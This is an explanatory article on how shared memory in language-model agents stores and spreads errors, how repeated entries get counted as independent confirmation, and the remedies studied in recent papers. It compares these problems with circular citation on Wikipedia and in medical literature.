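*Hippo* (2026) describes an early version of its memory system that stored a misleading lesson. One task asked which code repositories with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The program that wrote lessons could see this answer and stored advice to return N/A if no repository passed the threshold. Agents working on three related tasks retrieved the advice and answered N/A, although the correct answers named repositories. They failed all eight attempts at each task. The developers then hid the answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the user's projects by stars and verify the counts,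 and agents succeeded in every attempt on the same tasks. Because the developers made both changes at once, it is unclear which one mattered.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked for such harm more systematically by collecting 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without one. A language model compared the runs and traced 184 of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. In 70 of these the item was wrong, in 41 it was valid but did not apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the memory also held a better item. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory. Many of these may be due to chance, since agents that tried again without memory failed 9.7 percent of the tasks they usually solved.

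On two benchmarks, agents scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone. But lessons from failures also caused the most new mistakes, with agents failing 9.3 and 9.4 percent of the tasks they could usually solve without memory. An agent can spot a bad lesson by checking the run it came from, if that run was kept. When each lesson had a link to its original run, and instructions in the prompt covered when to consult it, the failure rates fell to 7.1 and 8.9 percent. Across all eight test suites, the links and instructions raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2 and the cost per task by 17 percent.

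### How a deleted rule comes back

The log of an earlier run can also bring back a bad rule after it has been deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction*. The catalogue example can illustrate it. An agent stores the rule "run ten workers and retry refusals". A second agent retrieves the rule and follows it successfully on a small catalogue, and the store keeps the log of that run. Someone then notices that the rule is bad and deletes it. Later, a third agent that has never seen the rule reads the recent successful logs to see what they have in common, finds ten workers and retries, and writes the same rule again.

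In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, M is the store of runs and S is the store of rules. For task τₖ, the agent retrieves a context from both, Cₖ = R(τₖ, Mₖ ∪ Sₖ), and uses it to produce a run eₖ with outcome yₖ. The stores then change as follows:

Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ ∪ {(τₖ, eₖ, yₖ)}

Sₖ₊₁ = U(Sₖ, Aₖ)

The system draws new rules from stored runs and maintains its rule set by, for example, adding, merging or deleting rules. A rule can shape a run, which is then stored and becomes a source of later rules. Deleting the rule leaves those stored runs in place, along with any rules that other agents have already derived from them, so a full repair has to find the dependent rules too.

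Wang and colleagues express the chance that one bad rule leads to another being stored as the product of three factors, q × α × η. Here q is the chance that the runs used to write a new rule include one in which the agent saw a bad rule, α is the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and η is the chance that the store accepts it. With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, each attempt to write a rule would have a 12 percent chance of storing a bad rule derived from such runs. Excluding runs in which the agent saw a bad rule would reduce q to zero, and a check that rejected every bad rule would reduce η to zero. The product describes a single attempt and does not imply that errors must multiply over time.

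An error can also persist in memory without showing in what agents say. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), injected errors could disappear from a model's ordinary answers but still surface in response to targeted questions.

### Keeping the runs and discarding the rules

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose *anti-persistence*, in which the agent stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. Before each task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or has the model turn them into one of three kinds of guidance: actions to imitate, a strategy, or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these four options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call and a bonus for options it has rarely tried. The agent discards the guidance when the task ends.

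The researchers compared this design with three others. Trajectory memory supplies stored runs, abstraction memory supplies stored rules, and joint memory supplies both. They tested all four with three models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Each agent completed ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved after the last round, averaged over three repetitions.

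| Model and benchmark | Trajectory | Abstraction | Joint | Anti-persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
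| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-persistence was not always the best method. With Gemma, it did worse than joint memory on ScienceWorld and scored 97.3 percent on ALFWorld, compared with 98.0 percent for Reflexion, an older method in which agents store written reflections on their attempts. Averaged over the three benchmarks, its lead over joint memory was about 19 points with Llama, the weakest model when run without memory, but less than one point with Gemma, the strongest. Stored rules may do less harm to an agent that is better at judging when to use them. Anti-persistence also averaged slightly fewer model calls than any other method in the paper, at about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for trajectory memory.

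A narrower test isolates the effect of storing the guidance. Two versions of the agent wrote guidance in the same way, but one discarded it and the other kept it for later tasks. Keeping it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on WebShop. Qwen's fell by 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. These drops are good evidence that keeping unvetted rules can hurt, but weaker evidence that errors reproduce, because later agents could have done badly just by following the stored rules, even if no rule re-entered the guidance through the logs.

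The direct evidence that errors reproduce is correlational. The researchers flagged a rule if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where they had retrieved it than on tasks where they had not. In most of the six settings, rules derived from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Task difficulty could produce the same pattern, because a sound rule that agents retrieve mostly for hard tasks would look harmful, and so would the rules derived from those tasks. The paper does not report how many rules were in each group, and it acknowledges that nobody has checked the totals against the detailed logs.

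Tests with vetted rules gave mixed results. In one, Qwen attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps and solved 23 percent without skills, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no skills, it solved about one fewer task with the wrong skills and about five more with the correct ones. Discarding every rule therefore also gives up a benefit. In another test, GPT-5.5 screened new skills before they entered an abstraction memory, which raised success on WebShop from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding the screened skills to the anti-persistence agent lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for either test.

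Anti-persistence does not remove the effects of temporary guidance from run logs. If the guidance leads an agent to start ten workers, the log still shows ten workers, and a later agent can draw the same conclusion from it.

### When the scorer is biased

All of these methods rely on something to score the runs, and a biased scorer can pass its preference on to later agents through the stored runs. *Memory Contagion* found this effect with a preference for long answers. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers stored the highest-scoring one. They built one memory using a scorer that favored long answers and another using an unbiased scorer, then compared the behavior of agents that retrieved from each.

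The study first assumed that the system could merge entries without losing any information. The preference for length still carried over, and the two groups of agents differed by 13.18. When a language model did the merging, the difference fell to 2.03, probably because summaries are shorter. So careful summarizing cannot remove a bias that was already in the runs, although ordinary summarizing happened to weaken this one. The size of these differences is hard to interpret, because the paper calculates them from scores that it defines as lying between 0 and 1, and no difference on that scale could exceed 1. Repeated rewriting can also damage sound entries, which is a separate problem.

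The effect appeared only in the oldest of the three models tested, a version of DeepSeek's chat model. It was zero for the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the study ran only once. The abstract reports 11.45 for a bias toward answers that cite authorities, but that came from a single run that the researcher could not reproduce, and the bias never carried over in 15 controlled runs. Newer models may be less likely to pick up the style of what they retrieve, but the six recent models in Xu, Yin and colleagues' study still copied outdated calls.

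## When repetition is taken for independent confirmation

Suppose a fourth agent in the catalogue example, D, is planning its own job and searches the shared memory for the API's limit. It finds A's note, B's plan and C's confirmation, all of which give the limit as 600 requests a minute. If D judges the figure by how many entries agree on it, the figure looks well established, although nobody has looked at the supplier's documentation since A did.

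*Circular confirmation* means counting restatements of a claim as further support for it. It can happen without any agent lying or even making a new mistake. People do it too, for instance when a newspaper copies a claim from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the newspaper.

### What three agreeing entries are worth

To quantify D's mistake, suppose that the limit is either 600 or 60, that D starts with even odds, and that a note like A's is right 65 percent of the time. After reading A's note alone, D should put the probability of 600 at 0.65. The note multiplies the odds of 600 by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

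If D treats the three entries as independent, it multiplies by 1.86 three times, which gives odds of about 6.4 to 1, or

0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³) ≈ 0.865.

But B and C took the number from A. Once A's note said 600, they would have written 600 whether or not it was true, so their entries don't change the odds, and the correct probability is still 0.65. With ten entries, nine of them copied from A's, D's method would give 0.998, but the correct probability would still be 0.65. If D checks any figure it is less than 80 percent sure of, three entries are enough to make it skip the check.

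### Reports that share a source without being copies

Suppose instead that the old page is a blurry scan and A, B and C each read it for themselves. The page may be out of date, which would mislead all three, or any one of them may misread a digit. Three readings offer some protection against misreading but none against an outdated page. Together they are stronger evidence than one independent report but weaker evidence than three independent reports.

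A standard formula gives the value of such reports in a simple case. Suppose that k reports each estimate the same quantity, that their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two reports have the same correlation ρ. The average of the reports then has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of n independent reports would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

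n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For three reports with ρ = 0.6, this is 3/2.2, or about 1.36. Ten such reports count as about 1.56 independent reports, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, or about 1.67. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. They also calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 percent of the time, a case that fits D's problem better. The last column below applies their values to D's even starting odds.

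| Correlation between reports | Worth of three agreeing reports, normal errors | Worth, yes-or-no reports | D's correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

*Split the Labor*, a 2026 paper on combining evidence, uses this kind of discount. It starts from the prior log-odds and adds a term for each source, but scales down the terms within any group of sources that depend on one another. To use such a rule, D would have to know which entries belong to the same group and how strongly their errors correlate, and a typical store records neither.

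### Precedents in sensor fusion and databases

Engineers ran into the same problem when they combined measurements from several sensors. If tracking stations exchange estimates of a ship's position, a station can receive its own measurement back as part of another station's estimate. Counting that measurement again makes the position look more certain than it is.

For independent estimates, the usual method adds their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997, is for cases where nobody knows the correlation. It takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of their sum:

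P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹,

where P₁ and P₂ are the covariance matrices of the two estimates (their variances, if each is a single number), P is that of the combined estimate, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Take two estimates that each have a variance of 4. Adding precisions gives a combined variance of 2, which is wrong if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 4 for any ω. As long as neither input understates its own uncertainty, the result won't either, whatever the correlation. The price is that two truly independent estimates also come out at 4, so the method throws away a real gain in accuracy.

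Database researchers have tried to detect copying directly. In *Integrating conflicting data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava estimated from the data which sources depend on one another and weighted their votes accordingly. The main evidence of copying is shared mistakes. Suppose two websites are each wrong about 20 percent of items, and each item has ten equally likely wrong values. If the sites work independently, they give the same wrong value for 0.4 percent of items. If one copies the other, they do so for 20 percent, 50 times as often. A shared correct value is much weaker evidence, since independent sites would both be correct for 64 percent of items, and a site and its copier for 80 percent.

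This method needs many items on which the sources overlap and some way to estimate which values are wrong, so three entries about one rate limit would not be enough. It would also have trouble distinguishing copying from shared habits, because agents can make the same mistake without reading each other's entries. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of larger and more accurate models correlate strongly even when the models come from different companies. The distinction may not matter much to D, though, because a shared mistake deserves less weight whether it came from copying or from a shared model.

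### Why the text can't show who copied whom

D could not reliably tell copies from independent findings by the wording of the entries alone. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, illustrates this with three analysts who predict that a firm will default. In one case, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has seen payment data and the third has interviewed suppliers. In the other, all three rely on the same credit-rating report but write different, detailed arguments. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the evidence is much stronger in the first.

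The paper takes its name from the Sybil attack in computer security, where one participant poses as many. An *epistemic Sybil* is a report that looks like extra support but adds no information. Formally, if Θ is the unknown fact and R is the set of reports already in hand, a further report Z is an epistemic Sybil when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

that is, when someone who already has R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. The definition does not mention intent, so C's honest "confirmed: 600" qualifies. Bara proves that no method that sees only the reports can always separate copying from corroboration, since the same set of reports can arise either way and call for different conclusions. A record of provenance helps, but it shows only that reports share a source and not how strongly their errors correlate.

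Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that wrote reports on synthetic documents and extracted estimates from them. When the number of reports on one document rose from 1 to 32, the ranges calculated by a method that assumed independence became far too narrow, and the share containing the true value fell from 94.0 to 26.3 percent. The problem disappeared when the number of reports stayed fixed and the number of independent documents behind them rose to 16. Errors in the agent's repeated readings of a document also had an estimated correlation of 0.72. By the formula above, 32 such readings would reduce reading errors only as much as about 1.4 independent ones.

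Merging entries that look alike is a common way to tidy a store, but Bara's last experiment suggests that it is a poor way to find copies. One such method sorted reports into groups meant to correspond to sources. Changing how similar the reports looked changed the average number of groups by 1.43, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Merging by similarity may therefore keep B's plan and C's review as separate support for 600 because they use different words, and it may merge two agents' separate tests of the server because both wrote "the limit is 60".

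### How models treat restated evidence

Models differ in whether they treat copies of a report as further evidence, and the wording of the copies also matters. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented news outlets. The two models run locally accepted far more of the false claims when three outlets carried the report than when one did, even when a note said that the copies shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account. It accepted 76 percent of the claims when the three reports were identical, but all of them when the wording differed. Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 71 percent with identical reports and 34 percent with reworded ones. Gemini Flash accepted 93 percent of the claims after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate.

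Rewording is a particular concern for shared memory because agents rarely write an entry back word for word. Naphade (2026) studied the effect of rewording in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, using 1,635 controversial questions and 15,058 documents that each argue for one side. The study found that paraphrasing one argument could persuade models more than adding distinct, independent support.

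Models can also recognize that two reports share a source and still count them as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examined this in medicine, where one clinical trial often produces several articles. Reviewers who follow the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to combining medical studies, link such articles and treat the trial as the unit of evidence. The models gave too much credit to several reports of one trial, and recognizing the link in a separate task did not ensure they used it when weighing the evidence.

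That gap between knowing and using may be quite general. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials with twelve models that received a proposed answer from a tool or another source. On a set of logic problems, models that had rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem. Models were also more likely to adopt mistakes they tended to make themselves than unfamiliar ones. If A's error is one that its model tends to make, other agents on that model may therefore be especially likely to accept A's note.

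According to Shao and colleagues, the 2026 paper *Copies or Sources?* by Gao, Li and colleagues found that telling models where documents came from could also reduce the weight they gave to documents that really were distinct. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is small given that one report that is right 65 percent of the time is worth 0.62.

Agents can also agree for a bad reason without reading one another's work. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents social media feeds of factual posts selected and ordered to hint at an unproven rumor. For each of 1,090 rumors, five agents separately interpreted the same feed, then judged whether it supported the rumor. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65 percent of the rumors overall. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent when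 the researchers took a majority vote of the five agents or had another model review their reports together with the feed. Because the five agents relied on the same misleading material, their agreement added little confirmation. The feeds were designed to mislead, however, and ordinary notes would probably mislead fewer agents.

### When counting each source once makes answers worse

Telling agents to count each source only once is the right remedy for exact copies, but it wastes information when applied to the three separate readings of a blurry page. Shao and colleagues measured how much information is lost.

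The experiment used 2,976 small generated puzzles, called worlds. Each has a hidden yes-or-no answer and three reports from each of two sources. Every report has a 65 percent chance of being right, but the correlation between reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, with 744 worlds at each level. At 0, the three reports share a source label but err independently, as if three agents had each run their own unreliable test of one server, while at 1 they always agree. The prompt gave the model the starting odds and the reports' reliability, correlation and sources, which was enough to calculate the correct probability.

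The researchers could therefore calculate a rule's error before testing any model. The table shows the average squared difference between each rule's probability and the correct one.

| Correlation | Count all reports as independent | Use each source's earliest report | Use the majority of each source's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
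| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 0.045 is equivalent to every answer being off by about 21 percentage points. It arises because agreement between reports is informative when they err independently, and using only one report from each source discards some of that information. Suppose the starting odds are even and all six reports say yes. If their errors are independent, the correct probability is 0.976, but using one report from each source gives 0.775. At correlations of 0 and 0.3, ignoring the fact that reports share a source produces a smaller error than using only the earliest report from each source. Taking the majority within each source is better than using the earliest report at every correlation below 1, partly because the earliest report sometimes disagrees with the others from its source.

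Four models then answered each puzzle, once without guidance and once with the instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. With the instruction, they followed the rule exactly every time. This replaced a correct method with a cruder one and raised their average squared error by 0.044 at zero correlation.

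The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had more to gain from the instruction because it overcounted. When the reports from a source were fully dependent, it gave three agreeing reports about as much weight as 2.9 independent ones. The instruction cut its error from 0.031 to 0.001 in that case but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 at zero correlation. GPT-6 Luna favored the starting odds and largely ignored the reports. It rarely followed the instruction exactly, yet its error at zero correlation fell from 0.079 to 0.065. So a developer can't judge whether the instruction helps by checking only whether a model follows it.

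The researchers also tried a note stating that copies and rewordings add nothing, while different original reports from one source may add something. The note never did noticeable harm, but it helped Haiku much less than the stricter instruction did when the reports were fully dependent.

A real store doesn't come with a table of correlations, which limits how far the best models' good results carry over. In an exploratory test, the researchers withheld the numerical correlation and described the dependence in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the number. Still, the results suggest that an entry in shared memory deserves no extra weight if it only restates another, but some if the agent reread the source. C's review would have been worth a little if C had opened A's link, even though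 the page was wrong.

### How one agent's notes crowd out a correction

Repetition can also keep an agent from seeing a correction, because a search returns only a few entries and restatements of the old claim can fill them. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that each had their own memory. It defines *memory echo* as the extra exposure a claim gains in search results through repetition without new independent evidence.

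For each of 190 questions, the researchers stored a wrong answer taken from a different question. They then created three histories. In one, nothing further happened. In another, the system retrieved the old answer six times but stored nothing. In the third, it stored a restatement after each of the six retrievals. In every history, the system then received the same verified correction, ran 30 more searches without storing anything, and was finally asked the question.

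To measure exposure, the researchers used a quantity they call echo density:

ED = Σ wᵣbᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ.

Here r is an entry's rank in the search results, bᵣ is 1 if the entry descends from the old answer and 0 if not, and sᵣ is its similarity to that answer. The weight wᵣ = 1/log₂(r + 1) makes entries nearer the top count more. If the top three of five results are close restatements of the old answer, ED is about 0.72.

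The read-only history gave the same results as storing the answer once, so retrieval alone had no effect. Write-back made a large difference, as these results with DeepSeek V4 Flash show. The ranges cover four memory systems.

| Measure | Stored once, or only retrieved | Retrieved and written back |
|---|---|---|
| Echo density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Searches that returned the correction | 100% | 69–80% |
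| Final answers that repeated the old claim | 0% | 20–23% |
| Correct final answers | 98% | 64–68% |

The effect persisted after the writing stopped, with echo density staying between about 0.65 and 0.69 over the 30 later searches. Correcting the original entry would not have been enough, because its six descendants were still in the store.

The researchers present the agreement among four memory systems as a sign that the effect does not depend on any one of them. But three of the systems had the same echo density, to three decimal places, in each of the 30 searches. These three probably ranked the same entries in the same way, so for this measure they amount to one test. The researchers also forced the write-backs, so the study does not show how often agents would restate a claim on their own.

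### A fix that needs a good correction

Li, Yao and colleagues propose a three-part remedy that acts on search results without changing the store. The system first groups entries that derive from the same source into families and keeps at most one entry from each. It then removes from the results any old entries that a verified correction has replaced. Finally, it instructs the model to prefer verified facts, and a check can replace the draft answer with a short passage from verified evidence.

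The remedy raised average accuracy across the four memory systems from 82.5 to 92.0 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2 to 91.6 percent with Kimi K2.6. Half of the answers came from the read-only histories, where DeepSeek was already right 98 percent of the time, so most of its gain must have come from the histories with write-back.

Two of the remedy's three parts, grouping entries and removing outdated ones, lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 82.5 percent with no remedy to 63.7 percent when used without the third. They removed the old answer but often gave the model nothing to use in its place. Adding the third part, verified evidence, raised accuracy to 91.2 percent. Much of the improvement thus came from showing the model the right answer, marked as verified, which a real system can do only if somebody has verified it.

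The full remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 percent when the correction was missing or unreliable. It also did harm on travel-planning tasks, where the agent had not been repeating old answers and the filter removed useful context. The benchmark supplied the family labels, whereas an agent's own store would have to record lineage at each write. Researchers have also tested two approaches based on the same reasoning: write gates that reject copies and teams that switch write-back off.

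### Weighing inferred sources instead of entries

If nobody has recorded which entries share a source, a system can try to infer it. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents CAMA (Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration), which does this for memory stores shared by several agents. It retrieves ten entries and estimates how much each one draws on up to six hidden sources of evidence. An entry can draw on several sources. CAMA treats recorded provenance only as a hint, because two entries from the same document may repeat each other on one question and complement each other on another.

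For each source j and each possible answer h, CAMA then calculates an average level of support:

βⱼ(h) = Σᵢ zᵢⱼsᵢ(h) / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the share of entry i that belongs to source j and sᵢ(h) is how strongly the entry supports h. Because this is an average, a source gains nothing from having more entries. The total score for an answer is Σⱼ ρⱼeⱼβⱼ(h). Here ρⱼ is the estimated reliability of the source (not a correlation, as in the earlier formula), and eⱼ is how clearly it appears among the retrieved entries, measured by its single strongest entry.

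Suppose D finds the three entries for 600 and a fourth from an agent that tested the server and measured 60. Counting entries gives three votes to one. If CAMA assigns the three to one source, the count is one source against one, and its reliability estimate can then favor the direct observation. CAMA also calculates an effective number of sources from their relative presence pⱼ. The formula in the paper's main setting is 1/Σpⱼ², which gives two here.

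When that number is low or the answers are close, CAMA can take up to three more steps. It can search the store again in different words, or follow a recorded link from an entry to the one it came from. Following links might show that B's plan and C's review both lead to A's note.

The researchers tested CAMA on three benchmarks for long-term memory, to which they added paraphrases and summaries of existing entries. The table shows how often each method, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the correct answer when copies of a wrong answer outnumbered the evidence for the correct one. MADAM-RAG, the best of the six methods compared with CAMA, has several agents debate conflicting evidence.

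| Method | MemoryAgentBench | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% | 31.8% | 28.7% |
| Plain retrieval | 38.7% | 36.9% | 33.4% |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 58.2% | 53.9% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 67.4% | 62.1% |

Majority voting did worse than simply giving the retrieved entries to the model, and it used four times as many tokens. CAMA used slightly more tokens than majority voting but only about half as many as MADAM-RAG. On MemoryAgentBench, CAMA's success rate fell from 71.2 to 48.2 percent without the step that sorts entries by source. It fell to 63.4 percent without provenance as a hint and to 64.8 percent without the ability to follow links.

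For these results, the researchers made the copies in known ways and trained CAMA on a separate part of the same benchmarks, using the correct answers. Copies that arise over months of real work may be harder to recognize, and Bara's proof means some will look exactly like independent findings. CAMA also searches only the store, so if no agent has ever tested the supplier's server, every link leads back to one old page.

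## Circular citation and retracted papers in human records

Journalists, encyclopedia editors and scientists also rely on shared records. Some of their errors have circulated for years, long enough for others to trace who copied whom and see whether a correction worked.

### How Wikipedia can become its own source

In 2011, Randall Munroe introduced the word *citogenesis* in his webcomic *xkcd* for a loop that begins when someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia. A writer copies the claim into a publication, and a Wikipedia editor then cites that publication as the claim's source. The word plays on "citation" and "cytogenesis", the formation of cells, according to *978*, explain xkcd's page about the comic.

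One circular citation formed within a few days. On the evening of Sunday, February 8, 2009, the day before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's choice for economy minister, someone added "Wilhelm" to his ten first names on Wikipedia. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the newspaper Bild printed the longer name on Monday's front page, and many other outlets used it too. On Tuesday the prankster explained the hoax anonymously on BILDblog, a media watchdog site. Spiegel Online later admitted that its writer had checked the name only on Wikipedia, although the news agency DPA had sent the correct version. According to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009), "Wilhelm" had already been removed from Wikipedia once, but someone restored it and cited one of the press stories.

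In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student in New York, added a made-up name, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, as a private joke. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites. On June 21, 2010, several British newspapers used it in stories about exotic animals living wild in the country, and Wikipedia eventually cited a newspaper article in support of the name. It also appeared in a 2014 book from Cambridge University Press, in a sentence about naturalists who had copied a mistake about the animal's toes from one another. Eric Randall exposed the hoax in *The New Yorker* in May 2014, and Wikipedia's editors removed the name after almost six years.

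Both errors began as jokes, but people could spread them without knowing that. Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes Alan MacMasters, a fictitious inventor of the toaster who had a Wikipedia article for more than a decade. The article included a photograph and a handful of citations.

### When a correction needs a source of its own

Since 2006, Wikipedia editors have been able to tag an unsourced statement "citation needed". The tag warns readers and prompts editors to look for a source, but a publication that copied the statement from Wikipedia can look like one. In 2014 an anonymous editor wrote that the comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When someone questioned this, an editor cited a newspaper article published after the claim was added to Wikipedia. Gorman denied the story on television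 in 2016.

Wikipedia also has a rule, WP:CIRCULAR, against citing Wikipedia, its mirror sites or publications that rely on it. An editor can easily recognize a mirror, but a newspaper rarely mentions that it took a detail from Wikipedia. Editors have kept a list of known citogenesis incidents since 2011. Book and Sword's *Wikipedia Culture, Journalistic Culture, and Academic Culture*, a personal blog post, compares keeping the list to trying to hold back the tide by talking to it.

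Dates are a more useful test, because a source older than an edit cannot have copied it. After the aardvark story came out, an editor on the talk page of Wikipedia's coati article asked others not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. However, this test also excludes later publications that did their own research.

An anonymous user objected that the editor was using one newspaper article to prove another wrong, and that people online now did call the animal a Brazilian aardvark. The second point had some force, because repetition can turn an invented name into a real one, although it can't make a wrong record of a supplier's rate limit correct.

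Something similar happened with "fluffle", supposedly a Canadian word for a group of rabbits. An editor added it to Wikipedia in 2007, and another removed it in 2010. It returned in 2015 with a source dated 2011, and by then the word was also appearing in books. The linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit only in 2023.

Even a correct fact can fail Wikipedia's sourcing rules. In 2009 someone changed the release year of the Casio F-91W watch from 1989 to 1991, and a BBC article repeated the wrong year in 2011. People who contacted primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but the BBC article counted as a reliable publication. The correct year returned for good only after the television station KSNV covered the mix-up in 2019, which gave editors an article to cite. A write gate that demands a citation could likewise accept a sourced error and reject a direct observation that nobody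 has published.

### How citation can give a claim authority

A claim can gain authority in the scientific literature without gaining evidence, even though papers are reviewed and list their sources. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. Greenberg collected the statements about this in English-language papers indexed by PubMed, a database of medical literature, up to October 2007, and recorded which papers each statement cited.

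The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations. Only ten papers reported original data directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers.

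The four supporting papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these data. No paper argued against the critical results, and most authors left them out. The laboratory behind the supporting papers had also published two of the critical ones, one of which it never cited again, although it cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

Greenberg named several ways in which citation can distort a claim's support. The last column of the table applies them to the catalogue example.

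| Distortion | Meaning | Possible equivalent in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors cite supporting data and ignore critical data | Agents link to A's note and ignore an entry that measured 60 |
| Citation diversion | An author cites a paper but changes what its content implies | An agent cites the measurement of 60 as a successful check of 600 |
| Amplification | Authors support the claim with papers that contain no data on it | D cites B's plan as evidence for 600 |
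| Citation transmutation | A hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone | "Possibly 600" becomes "the limit is 600" |
| Dead-end citation | The cited paper does not address the claim | An entry links to a page that gives no limit |

Diversion began with a paper that found neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation. Within ten years, those three citations led to 7,848 supportive *citation paths*, or chains of citations from one paper to another.

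Path counts need careful interpretation because they grow much faster than citation counts. If ten papers cite a review, and the review cites four data papers, there are 14 citations but 54 paths: ten to the review, four from it, and 40 through it. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations rose sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. The path count shows how many routes led readers to the claim, but it is a poor measure of how many authors had come to believe it.

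Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all these routes, and none contained original data on the claim. A reader who started from almost any paper would probably reach one of these reviews, which would lead them to the supporting data.

Transmutation affected a more specific claim, that β amyloid builds up before other changes in the muscle. One paper reported that its observations "may represent early changes", and another cited it for the claim that the buildup comes first, without that qualification. Of the 37 citations used to support this claim, nine were to papers that did not discuss timing.

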